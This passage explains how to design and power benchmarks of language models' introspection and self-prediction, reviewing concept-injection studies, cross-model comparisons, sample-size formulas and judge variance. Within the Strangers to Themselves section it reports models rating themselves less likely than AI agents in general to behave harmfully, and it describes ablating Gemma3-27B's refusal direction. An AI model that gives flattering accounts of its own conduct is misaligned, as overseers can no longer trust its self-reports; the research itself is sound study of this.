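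Tal Yarkoni extended the argument to tasks, experimenters and research sites in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2020). One of his examples is an eyewitness experiment that dozens of laboratories repeated with the same video. The data couldn't show whether the effect would appear with another video, however many people watched that one. Similarly, a benchmark that tests one model on thousands of items can't show whether the result would hold for another model.

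For a comparison of two prompts on one model,

measured delta = average effect over models + this model's deviation from that average + noise from items and runs.

Adding more items and runs shrinks only the last term. If the deviations have variance σ²ₘ, they contribute σ²ₘ/M to the variance of an average over M independently chosen models, so with one model they contribute the full σ²ₘ.

Suppose the effect of reflection has a standard deviation of 8 points across models. This number is invented, and the researcher couldn't estimate it from her data. Even with unlimited test items, her delta of 10 points would give a 95% interval of about −6 to +26 points for the average effect across models. With her actual 40 items, the interval would be about −14 to +34 points.

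Treating the model as fixed is reasonable when the question is about that model. A company that has already chosen a model needs to know which prompt works better on it, not which works better on average across models. Treating models as a random sample has the same weakness as treating items as one. Researchers use the models they can afford and get access to, so the interval doesn't account for a systematic preference for, say, small open models.

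### When several models agree

A simple way to use several models is to count how many scores change in the same direction. If an intervention were equally likely to raise or lower each model's score, the probability that all five models' scores would change in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. With six models, it would be about 0.03. A two-sided sign test uses only the directions of the changes, so it can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with five models. Tests that also use the sizes of the changes can reach it, but they need more assumptions.

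The calculation treats the models as independent coin tosses, but models from one family often share training data and methods, and some share most of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If six models came from two families and all members of a family always gave the same result, there would be only two independent tosses, and they would agree half the time by chance. The design effect used earlier for similar items also covers less extreme cases. With three models per family and an invented correlation of 0.8 within families, it is 1 + 2 × 0.8, or 2.6, so the six models count as about 2.3 independent ones.

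Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they asked each model which sentence was better, and separately calculated which one it was more likely to produce. They then correlated each model's answers with its own sentence probabilities and with those of every other model.

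If models could access their own knowledge of grammar, each model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than any other model's. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between a model's match with itself and its match with a close relative (a copy trained from a different random start, a version with different later training, or another member of the family). Only unrelated models matched significantly worse. A model can therefore seem to have special knowledge of itself just because it was compared with a very different model.

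### Concept injection in Claude

The risks of generalising from one model are easiest to see in the concept-injection experiments. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activations are the numbers each layer passes to the next. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the first of these experiments by adding patterns that represent concepts to Claude's activations. Anthropic announced the findings in *Signs of introspection in large language models* on 29 October 2025.

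In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey made activation patterns for 50 randomly chosen words. For each word, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, did so before mentioning the concept, named the right concept, and wrote coherently.

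Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate a score, but the inflation seems small here, because the model succeeded on 18% of 50 trials with a reworded prompt (Wilson interval 10% to 31%). No publicly released Claude model reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts into Opus 4.1 also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

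Lindsey tested nine released Claude models and suggested that introspection improves with general capability, because Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But these are successive versions of the same model, so their results are close to a single observation. Among the other seven, capability and success were not strongly related. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes reported many injections that hadn't happened, and models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant showed no net ability. The results from Claude alone therefore gave some evidence that later training mattered, but little that size did.

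### Zero in 400 on Llama 3.1 405B

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude, because injecting a concept requires access to the model's activations. An independent researcher tried it on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, and found no successes in 400 trials under the same four criteria. The model also produced no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. At low injection strengths it wrote normally and never mentioned the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability came from Anthropic's training and was not general to large assistant models.

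Lederman and Mahowald (2026) got a positive result from the same Llama model in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts at eight layers. Among the model's coherent answers, the share that reported an injected thought ranged from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30. The share that also named the right concept ranged from 0.7% at layer 80 to 12.9% at layer 30. The model gave no false alarms in 50 trials without an injection.

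Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap, and the most important is probably the layer. The main test, which had zero successes, used layer 84 of 126, the same relative depth that worked best in Claude. Further checks used layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald's best layer was only a quarter of the way through the model. Zero successes in 400 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%, as calculated earlier, so it doesn't conflict with their 0.7% at layer 80.

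The 400 trials also covered only two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, with two versions of the prompt. Concepts vary widely in how easily models notice them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* split 500 concepts into two groups by how often Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, detected them. The average detection rate was 66.1% for the 242 easier concepts and 8.8% for the 258 harder ones. If concepts split the same way for Llama, two chosen at random would both be hard about 27% of the time. Testing each concept 200 times would give a precise result for those two concepts, but it wouldn't show how often the model detects others.

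The criteria for success also differed. Lindsey's criteria count an incoherent answer as a failure, whereas Lederman and Mahowald excluded such answers before calculating their rates. They also didn't require the model to report the thought before naming it, and their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, was told to accept related words, such as "weather" for "lightning". Llama's 12.9% therefore can't be compared directly with Claude's 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 400 trials. A more lenient judge might have passed a few borderline answers, but it probably wouldn't have changed the general pattern, in which coherent answers left out the concept and incoherent ones included it.

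Finally, the independent researcher ran a quantised copy of the model, which saves memory by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The rounding slightly changes the activations and could have disturbed the effect. Testing this would require comparing both formats at the same layers with the same concepts. The layer and the choice of concepts could explain the null result even if the rounding had no influence.

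### Other open models and what survives

Other groups found the effect in smaller models. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reproduced the basic pattern of frequent detection and few false alarms in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, and largely in Gemma3-27B. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as the Llama model, almost never reported an injection.

A model's activations can also contain a signal that its answers don't show. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and removed the injection before asking about it. The model's answers denied any injection, but its activations contained a clear signal of one, which weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by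 only 0.6%. A low score can therefore depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

The table shows the main results for single models. Because the success criteria differ, the percentages don't form a ranking.

| Model | Concepts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | All four criteria | About 20% at the best setting |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 2 | All four criteria | 0 of 400 |
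| Llama 3.1 405B | 821 | Right concept named, among coherent answers | 0.7% to 12.9%, depending on the layer |
| Qwen3-235B | 821 | Right concept named, among coherent answers | 1.3% to 13.9%, depending on the layer |
| Gemma3-27B | 500 | Injection reported and right concept named | 4.6% at a low strength |

The claim that some language models can detect an injected concept is well supported, since several groups have found the effect in models from different companies. These results also show that the ability doesn't come only from Anthropic's training. Lindsey's 20% is still valid as a measurement of one version of Claude. There is little support for the claim that every large assistant model has the ability or that size determines it, since a 27-billion-parameter model shows the effect and a 72-billion-parameter model failed the same kind of test.

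The evidence about training is much stronger, because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares versions of one model instead of different models. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, published a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. Afterwards, it reported an injection 9.8 percentage points more often in trials with one than in trials without one.

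The researchers then trained the earlier copy themselves. Ordinary preference training gave an advantage of 14.4 points. Training on only the better answers gave −13.5, and reversing the preferences gave −21.8. The negative scores mean that false alarms outnumbered correct detections. Preference training had a similar benefit in Gemma3-27B. This is good evidence that preference training can cause the ability in these two models, although other kinds of training might too.

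### What the models detect

Testing more models doesn't help if they can all pass in the same unintended way. In Lindsey's design, every injection puts the model in an unusual state, so a model could pass by noticing that something was odd, without recognising that its activations had been interfered with. Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding trials in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injection" or "no interference", they often answered "injection" on these trials.

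Both models failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart even when the test offered prompt manipulation as a third choice. Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues argue that the original two-way test can't establish introspection, because general sensitivity to anything unusual would produce the same answers. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection.

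Lederman and Mahowald's data suggest something similar. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models seem to detect an injection without identifying the concept, and then fill in a common word.

The extra questions in Lederman and Mahowald also show why a few simple controls may not be enough. Injections rarely made either model answer "yes" to ordinary questions such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. But in one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it could feel its hands, after a prompt told it that a researcher could switch on that sensation. Models with an injection also falsely reported that a researcher had injected a different model, which they had no way of knowing. At many layers, they made this claim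 about as often as they reported their own injection. They reported their own injection more often only at certain layers.

*Introspection or entropy?* reproduces the basic effect in open models but argues that these models don't meet two of Lindsey's requirements for introspection: that the report comes from an internal process and that the model represents its own state. None of these studies tested Claude, for which the same controls might give a different result.

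### *Strangers to Themselves*

Studying several models also lets researchers check whether a model's prediction is really about that model. Blandfort and Pawar did this in the twelve-model study described earlier. On each of the nine behavioural tests, they measured how often a model showed a certain behaviour under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer in each of several school subjects. They then correlated those rates with predictions from various sources.

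| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, averaged, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

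The model had no detectable advantage from being asked about itself, and other models' descriptions of themselves fitted its behaviour at least as well. Only the comparison with the 0.28 and the 0.35 shows this. Researchers who tested only this model could easily have mistaken the 0.24 for self-knowledge, because the model's predictions about itself improved when it had more information and the average correlation was positive on all nine tests.

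On the test of abandoned answers, Llama 3.3 70B's predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20 when it saw the exact questions. The average behaviour of the other models, a measure that uses no information from Llama, correlated with Llama's behaviour at 0.37. Models tend to abandon their answers on the same subjects, so a model that knows roughly how AI assistants behave can predict part of its own behaviour.

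The comparison of 0.24 with 0.35 slightly exaggerates the other models' advantage, because averaging many predictions removes some of their noise. A fairer comparison uses each model's predictions separately. These correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, an advantage of only 0.02.

The tests differ in how much a model could know about itself in particular. After allowing for the noise ceiling, only about 4% of the variation in the test of school subjects was specific to a model, because the same subjects were hard for all the models. On some tests of tool-using agents, the share was about 97%. The lack of a self-advantage is therefore nearly uninformative on the school subjects and more informative on the agent tests. But in the agent tests the model saw only the start of a long interaction, so it may have failed because the rest was hard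 to predict.

The study doesn't rule out a little self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour could explain, a model's predictions about itself still correlated with its own behaviour at 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Some of this correlation could come from general knowledge that the other models lacked. They also found no significant improvement in larger models' descriptions of themselves, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

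Naming the model had one clear effect, which appeared on six tests where a high rate would be harmful. When models had only a description of the situation, they estimated rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it wouldn't do something harmful is therefore weak and somewhat biased evidence.

Even this study's twelve models have only nine different sets of weights, because three large models each appear twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. The published intervals come from resampling model-test pairs. Results for the same model or the same test are probably related, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow for claims about new models and new tests.

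### Designs that find a self-advantage

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. They trained a model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, using questions about simple properties of its answers, such as the second character or whether a number was even. They then trained a different model on the same examples and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new sets of prompts. The table gives the accuracy for one pair of models.

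| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Testing in both directions is a strength of this design. Write each accuracy as the predictor's general skill, plus the predictability of the target, plus a self-advantage s if the two are the same model. Adding the two self-predictions and subtracting the two predictions of the other model cancels the skill and the predictability, which leaves 2s:

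2s = (48.5 + 49.4) − (36.6 + 31.8) = 29.5 points.

The average self-advantage is therefore about 15 points. Neither a strong predictor nor an easily predicted target could produce it. It also doesn't seem to come from training the outside model too little, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Even the 2024 results had limits. Before the special training, models did about as well as a rule that always gave the most common answer. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points. No model could reliably predict properties of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story it would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure (76.5% against 74.5%). Three of the four models came from OpenAI, so the results aren't four independent confirmations.

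Naphade and colleagues looked for a self-advantage in models without special training. Their four tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's next answer and guessing a secret word from clues the model had written earlier. Across the models they compared, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), which is moderate evidence. They don't control for how similar the models are, and six of the eleven models they list come from Google or OpenAI. Nearly all the models also scored above 90% on the guessing game, which leaves little room to find a difference.

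Song and colleagues' results suggest a stricter version of both experiments, in which the other model predicting the target is very similar to it. If the target still predicted itself better than a copy trained from a different random start did, dissimilarity between the models would be a much weaker explanation for its advantage.

These positive results don't necessarily contradict *Strangers to Themselves*. A model asked to predict the second character of its next answer may be able to work out part of that answer internally and then read off the character. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can't predict a rate across many situations this way, because it never computes that rate when it answers any one of them. This explanation fits the failures Binder and colleagues found with long responses and with giving way under pressure, but nobody has yet shown that it is the reason for them.

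A simple classifier can serve as a useful outsider. In an earlier test by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input text's initial numerical representation, before the model had processed it. These predicted the labels about as well as the models did, so the original success didn't require access to activations. When the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

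The researcher could add a cross-model control to her benchmark by giving a second model the same 40 situations and asking it what the first model would do. Suppose the second model got 27 right. The first model's 26 correct forecasts with the plain prompt would then be no evidence that it knows something about itself that the second model doesn't. To cancel out differences in forecasting skill, she would also have to record the second model's behaviour and have each model predict both itself and the other.

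### Version, provider and quantisation

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system being tested. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing a single internal direction linked to refusals from Gemma3-27B raised its detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The increase in detection is larger than many differences between separately trained models. A company that retrains its assistant to refuse more or less often could unintentionally change the assistant's self-knowledge score in the same way.

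Models are often quantised to save money. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on the eight processors that the independent researcher rented. At 8 bits it takes up about half as much. Hosting companies may run the same open model at different precisions. Naphade and colleagues sent their requests through OpenRouter, which passes them on to such companies, so the model's name alone doesn't show which copy answered.

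Differences between hosts matter especially for self-prediction, because the prediction and the behaviour it is checked against have to come from the same backend. If they came from different hosts, the benchmark would partly measure how well one version of the model predicts another. The difference may be small, as it was for Anand's two copies of one judge, but a researcher can check it by running the same items on each host.

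Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Binder and colleagues therefore compared both models' predictions with the behaviour of the newly trained version. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on the models' own records, then measured their behaviour again. The models had learned some narrow facts about themselves, but those facts partly described how the models behaved before training.

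### The case for studying one model closely

A survey of many models can miss an ability that a closer study would find. If researchers test every model with the same prompt, layer and strength, a model may fail only because those settings don't suit it, as probably happened with Llama 3.1 405B. Finding good settings for each model takes time, and researchers with a fixed amount of it may not have enough for any model if they test twenty. A success in one carefully tested model is therefore better evidence about whether any model has the ability than failures in twenty models tested hurriedly.

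Studying one model closely is also the practical way to learn how an ability works. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* focused on Gemma3-27B, the best performer among open models of its size. It swapped parts of the activations between concepts the model detected easily and concepts it usually missed. Replacing the component along one direction lowered detection of the easy concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%, and replacing everything else lowered it to 44.4%. Detection therefore doesn't depend only on a single direction that makes the model say "yes". The paper also found that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms.

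A detailed result on one model gives other researchers something specific to test. The same team also removed refusals from four other open models and found similar increases in detection. Those checks took far less work than the original analysis, and they make the evidence that refusals affect detection stronger than it would be from Gemma alone.

Some controls don't require a second model. *Strangers to Themselves* asks the same model about itself and about "capable AI agents in general", using the same items and scoring. The researcher could add the general question to her benchmark with 40 more forecasts per prompt. If reflection improved both kinds of forecast equally, it would probably be helping the model reason about AI assistants, and she would have no reason to call the gain self-knowledge.

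## How many items, runs, judges and models are enough

With 40 items, the researcher in the invented example was unlikely to learn whether reflection helps. If it really improved the score by 10 points, her measured delta would fall outside the noise band of ±18 points only about 19% of the time. That 19% is her design's statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

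### The sample-size formula

A real difference, δ, has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time: 1.96 to reach the edge of the noise band, and another 0.84 so that 80% of measured deltas fall beyond it. If V is the variance of the item-by-item differences, the standard error is √(V/n), and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ² ≈ 7.85 × V / δ².

In the invented example, reflection changed the marks on 35% of the items and the average difference was 0.10, so V = 0.35 − 0.10² = 0.34. (The earlier figure of 0.35 comes from dividing by 39 instead of 40.)

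| Real difference to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 67 |
| 10 points | 267 |
| 5 points | 1,067 |
| 3 points | About 3,000 |
| 1 point | About 26,700 |

These counts assume that the items are unrelated. If each situation appears in five versions, the earlier design effect of 3 would raise the requirement from 267 items to about 800, drawn from 160 situations.

Miller gives the same formula with separate terms for items and runs. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, so Miller recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions. The example repeats the pairing error mentioned earlier, and the correct figure is 727 items.

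Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked the formula on real results from three pairs of models on a public leaderboard. For each pair, Kotawala calculated the number of items needed for 80% power and drew that many at random 1,000 times. Kotawala detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws.

Standard power calculators are easy to misuse. Many assume that the two conditions use different items, and return the number needed for each condition. A researcher might then allow for pairing by multiplying this number by one minus the correlation. In Kotawala's example, with scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, three of the five tools and formulas tested gave 515 items when used this way. The correct number is 1,028, because the variance of a difference includes the variances of both scores and the shortcut counts only one.

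### The smallest difference worth knowing about

Halving δ quadruples the number of items, so the choice of δ usually matters more than anything else in the formula. The right δ depends on what someone will do with the result. Reflection makes every answer longer and more expensive, so the researcher might adopt it only for a gain of at least 10 points, in which case 267 items are enough. A company that handles millions of refund requests might care about a gain of 3 points, and would need about 3,000 items.

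She should choose δ before she sees the results. Her measured difference of 10 points had a confidence interval from −8 to +28. If she planned the next study around the upper end, the formula would give a sample size of only 34 items.

Putting the measured difference into the sample-size formula also adds nothing to the significance test. Kotawala does this to describe how well a benchmark can separate two models, and shows that the result only restates the p-value. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 items, with p = 0.049. By the formula, 10,042 items is about half the number needed to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time. The same is true of any result that just reaches significance. Such a result is 1.96 standard errors from zero, while 80% power requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, and (1.96/2.8)² is 0.49.

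The number of items needed to tell two models apart can depend as much on the variance of the difference between their marks as on the size of that difference. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, Kotawala found one neighbouring pair 1.73 points apart and another 1.88 points apart. The first comparison needed 778 items and the second needed 5,786. The first pair's marks had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the variation cancelled when one model's marks were subtracted from the other's, while the second pair's marks had a correlation of only 0.45. The second pair's difference was also concentrated in certain subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to about 39,000 items.

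### When to buy items and when to buy repeats

In the invented repeat run earlier, run noise contributed about 0.25 to the variance. Rounding that to 0.24 leaves 0.10 of the total 0.34 as variation between items. With K runs per prompt, V becomes 0.10 + 0.24/K. The table shows what it takes to detect a 10-point difference.

| Runs per prompt | V | Items needed | Forecasts to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
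| 1 | 0.34 | 267 | 534 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 173 | 692 |
| 5 | 0.148 | 116 | 1,160 |
| 10 | 0.124 | 97 | 1,940 |

Running each item five times reduces the number of items needed by more than half but more than doubles the number of forecasts. Even with unlimited runs, 78 items would still be needed.

If new items take no extra work to produce, running each item once gives the smallest error for a fixed number of forecasts. The error from variation between runs depends only on the total number of forecasts, while the error from variation between items shrinks only with new items. Zhu and colleagues prove this for scores from judges, and recommend one answer per scenario until the scenarios run out. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches the same result for ordinary noise between calls. In another of Miller's examples, raising the runs per item from one to ten on 198 items lowers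 the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. With the same variances, using those 1,980 calls on different items would lower it to about 4.

New items do cost something, especially if an expert has to write each situation and the researcher has to record the model's behaviour in it. If a new item costs c times as much as collecting and marking one more pair of forecasts, the cheapest number of runs is

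K = √( c × run variance / item variance ).

With c = 10, this gives √(10 × 2.4), or about five runs. With c = 1, it gives between one and two.

Repeats are also more useful when the claim is about a fixed list of tasks, because there is then no uncertainty about how the model would do on new tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) considered 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs in total. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the repeated tasks mostly gave the same result twice, the unobserved runs would probably match the observed ones too, which justified a narrower interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 runs chosen at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

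Cheng and colleagues also prove that some repeat runs are necessary. If a model always gives the same result on each task, one run per task yields the exact score, but the evaluator cannot tell that it is exact, so a valid interval must stay wide in case other runs would have differed. This applies only to claims about the 880 tasks themselves.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes repeating some questions more than others. Researchers first ask every question a few times, then use most of the remaining calls on the questions with the most variable results. This is efficient if the first estimates of variability are good. But if each question is first asked twice and marked right or wrong, a question the model gets right half the time will receive two matching marks half the time. It would then show no variation and get no further calls.

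### Adding judges

So far, these counts cover a claim about one particular judge. If the researcher only wants to know whether reflection raises the score that this judge would give, 267 items with one run remain enough. For a claim about judges in general, she has to allow for their leanings, which had an invented standard deviation of 4 points per condition. With J judges, leanings add 2 × 0.04²/J, or 0.0032/J, to the variance of the delta. To detect 10 points with 80% power, the total variance can be at most 0.10²/7.85, or 0.00127. The number of items is therefore

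n = 0.34 / ( 0.00127 − 0.0032/J ).

With one judge, leanings alone contribute 0.0032, and with two they contribute 0.0016. Both exceed the limit, so no number of items is enough.

| Judges | Items needed | Forecasts | Marks if every judge marks every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No number is enough | – | – |
| 3 | About 1,640 | 3,280 | 9,840 |
| 5 | About 540 | 1,080 | 5,400 |
| 10 | About 360 | 720 | 7,200 |

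Three judges need so many items because their leanings account for most of the permitted variance. Five judges need fewer marks in total than three or ten. To detect a difference of 3 points instead of 10, she would need at least 28 judges. So for small differences, it is more realistic to reduce the leaning with a clearer rubric or restrict the claim to a named judge.

The calculation treats the judges as independent draws from a population, although judges from one family may lean the same way. It also treats the 4 points as known. If she had to estimate the leaning from only three judges, the multiplier would rise from 1.96 to 4.30. The calculation keeps the variance at 0.34 for any number of judges, although averaging several marks would remove some of their inconsistency. If the variance did stay the same, rotating five judges among the items would work as well as having all five mark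 every item, with a fifth of the marks. The calculation also ignores noise in the record of behaviour and any mistakes that all the judges share.

The trade-off between items and judges is just as steep in real data. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand calculated it for MT-Bench using the benchmark's own grading instructions. A reliability of 0.75 required either two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77. A reliability of 0.78 required either three judges with 30 items or one judge with 209. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items, because the ceiling for a single judge is just below that.

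A claim about language models in general also requires a minimum number of models, calculated in the same way. With the invented standard deviation of 8 points across models, detecting an average effect of 10 points takes at least six models.

### Where the variation was in a safety test and an exam

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing of New York University measured how the sources of error differ between benchmarks. One benchmark was AILuminate, which tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Messing took four models' responses to 36 requests and dropped three of the 144 responses. Three judges rated the remaining 141, with five wordings of the marking prompt and eight repeats.

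Differences between judges accounted for 73% of the variance of the overall safety score. Differences in the judges' average ratings contributed 43.8%, disagreements about particular items 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording 12.4%. Most of the rest, 20.8%, came from differences between items within the same hazard category. Random variation between repeats contributed less than 0.5%. The judges' share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge, so a single unusual judge doesn't explain their large share.

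Messing then used these estimates to project the standard error of 360 possible designs.

| Design, all with 141 items | Cost | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one judge, no repeats | 1 | Starting point |
| Three prompts, three judges, no repeats | 9 times | 49% lower |
| Five prompts, three judges, eight repeats | 120 times | Only a further 5% reduction |

Replacing some items with extra judges lowered the standard error by 9% at the original cost. The large gain in the second row therefore required a bigger budget as well as a better allocation.

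The second benchmark, MMLU, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions that needs no judge. About 80% of the variance came from differences between questions or subjects, and only 2.7% from the wording of the prompt. Messing simulated different ways of allocating a fixed budget across up to 200 questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation planned from a 30-question pilot. The planned allocation used new questions first and new prompt wordings once the questions ran out. At large budgets, it had about half the error of a design that stopped improving after using every question once.

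These shares don't transfer directly to the researcher's delta. They describe a single score, which a judge's severity affects in full, but severity largely cancels when the same judge marks both prompts. Messing also acknowledges that the statistical model leaves out interactions between judges and the systems they mark. Such interactions, in which a judge leans for or against a particular system, limit a comparison. The study is strong evidence that the largest source of error depends on the type of benchmark, but it doesn't show how many judges a comparison of two prompts needs.

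More data can also make a confidence interval less trustworthy if the interval leaves out variation between judges and prompts. Messing tested ordinary 95% intervals on 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, computing each interval from one judge and one prompt. He treated the average over three judges and five prompts as the true value. With 2,000 pairs, only 78% of the intervals contained that value, because each had narrowed around the result for its own judge and prompt.

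### What a small pilot can find

A pilot is a trial run for a larger study. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies* describes its purpose as improving the feasibility, reliability and validity of the final design. A benchmark pilot should vary every factor that might affect scores, so that the results show which ones do.

The researcher could take 20 of her situations, run both prompts three times on each, and have four judges mark every forecast, for a total of 120 forecasts and 480 marks. She could also have one judge mark the forecasts a second time. Four comparisons would then separate the main sources of variation in the marks.

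| What she compares | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Two marks from one judge for the same forecast | The judge's inconsistency |
| Forecasts from different runs for the same item and prompt | Run noise |
| The delta according to each judge | Differences in leaning |
| The delta on each item, after allowing for run noise | Variation between items |

A researcher can divide the variance from items, runs and judges by the number of each in a proposed design, add the results, and see which increase lowers the total most for its cost. In Messing's simulations, this method always picked the best single change when the data followed the assumed model. On real data, a pilot an eighth the size of the full experiment led to the same general advice.

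A pilot's numbers are much less reliable than its ranking of the sources of noise. Suppose the four judges' leanings had a measured standard deviation of 4 points. Even if the pilot had enough items to remove all other noise, the 95% interval for the true value would run from about 2 to 15 points. At the lower end, one judge could be enough to detect a 10-point difference, while at the upper end she would need about 35. She could conclude that the judges differ, but any number of judges she calculated would be only a rough guide. The pilot's delta would be even less useful for choosing δ, because 20 items give a very wide interval.

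A pilot can also reveal faults before the full run. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand found that some reasoning models returned empty replies as judges, because the limit on reply length left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. This silently removed a judge from the panel. On MMLU, Messing excluded one prompt wording that didn't ask for a single letter, because it led to many cut-off answers. Marking those answers wrong would have raised the share of variance attributed to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, and a researcher who didn't read the replies would have spent the budget on more prompt wordings because of a formatting error.

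Choosing better items may also be an alternative to adding more. Situations that the model always or never forecasts correctly under both prompts contribute nothing to a delta. Anand's selected items, for example, had the highest single-judge ceiling with current judges. But selected items no longer represent the original population, so the size of a difference on them may not hold elsewhere.

### Correlations and calibration scores

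The sample-size formula works for any score that is an average of one value per item. Many self-knowledge results are correlations, which usually need more data. For a true correlation r, an approximate formula for telling it from zero with 80% power is

n = ( 2.8 / z )² + 3, where z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ).

Detecting a correlation of 0.25 between predicted and recorded behaviour takes about 123 situations. With 40, a measured correlation of 0.25 has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.52. Telling 0.25 from 0.35 takes about 1,300 situations in each of two independent groups. Comparing two predictors on the same situations may take fewer, but neither approach raises the limit that noise in the recorded behaviour puts on the correlation.

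Messing's own paper includes a correlation calculated from too few cases. It reports a rank correlation of 0.80, across four categories of request, between the projected reduction in error and the improvement in agreement with human votes. Four categories can be ordered in only 24 ways, and a third of those orderings give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative.

Small samples also inflate the most common calibration score, the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort forecasts into bins by stated confidence, then average the absolute gaps between mean confidence and success rate across the bins. Each bin holds only some of the items, so its success rate is noisy. Because the gaps are absolute, noise in different bins can't cancel out and raises the score. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero, but with 100 forecasts in ten equal bins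 and success rates of around 70%, it would score about 0.11 on average. With 1,000 forecasts, it would still score about 0.04.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly drew samples from 771 test sentences and calculated a model's ECE on each sample. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences per sample and 0.240 with 500, with standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.008. The upward bias in the smaller samples was modest because the model was badly calibrated, so real gaps between confidence and accuracy outweighed the noise in most bins. The standard deviation of 0.008 understates how much ECE would vary across new sentences, because samples of 500 from the same 771 overlap heavily. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.013.

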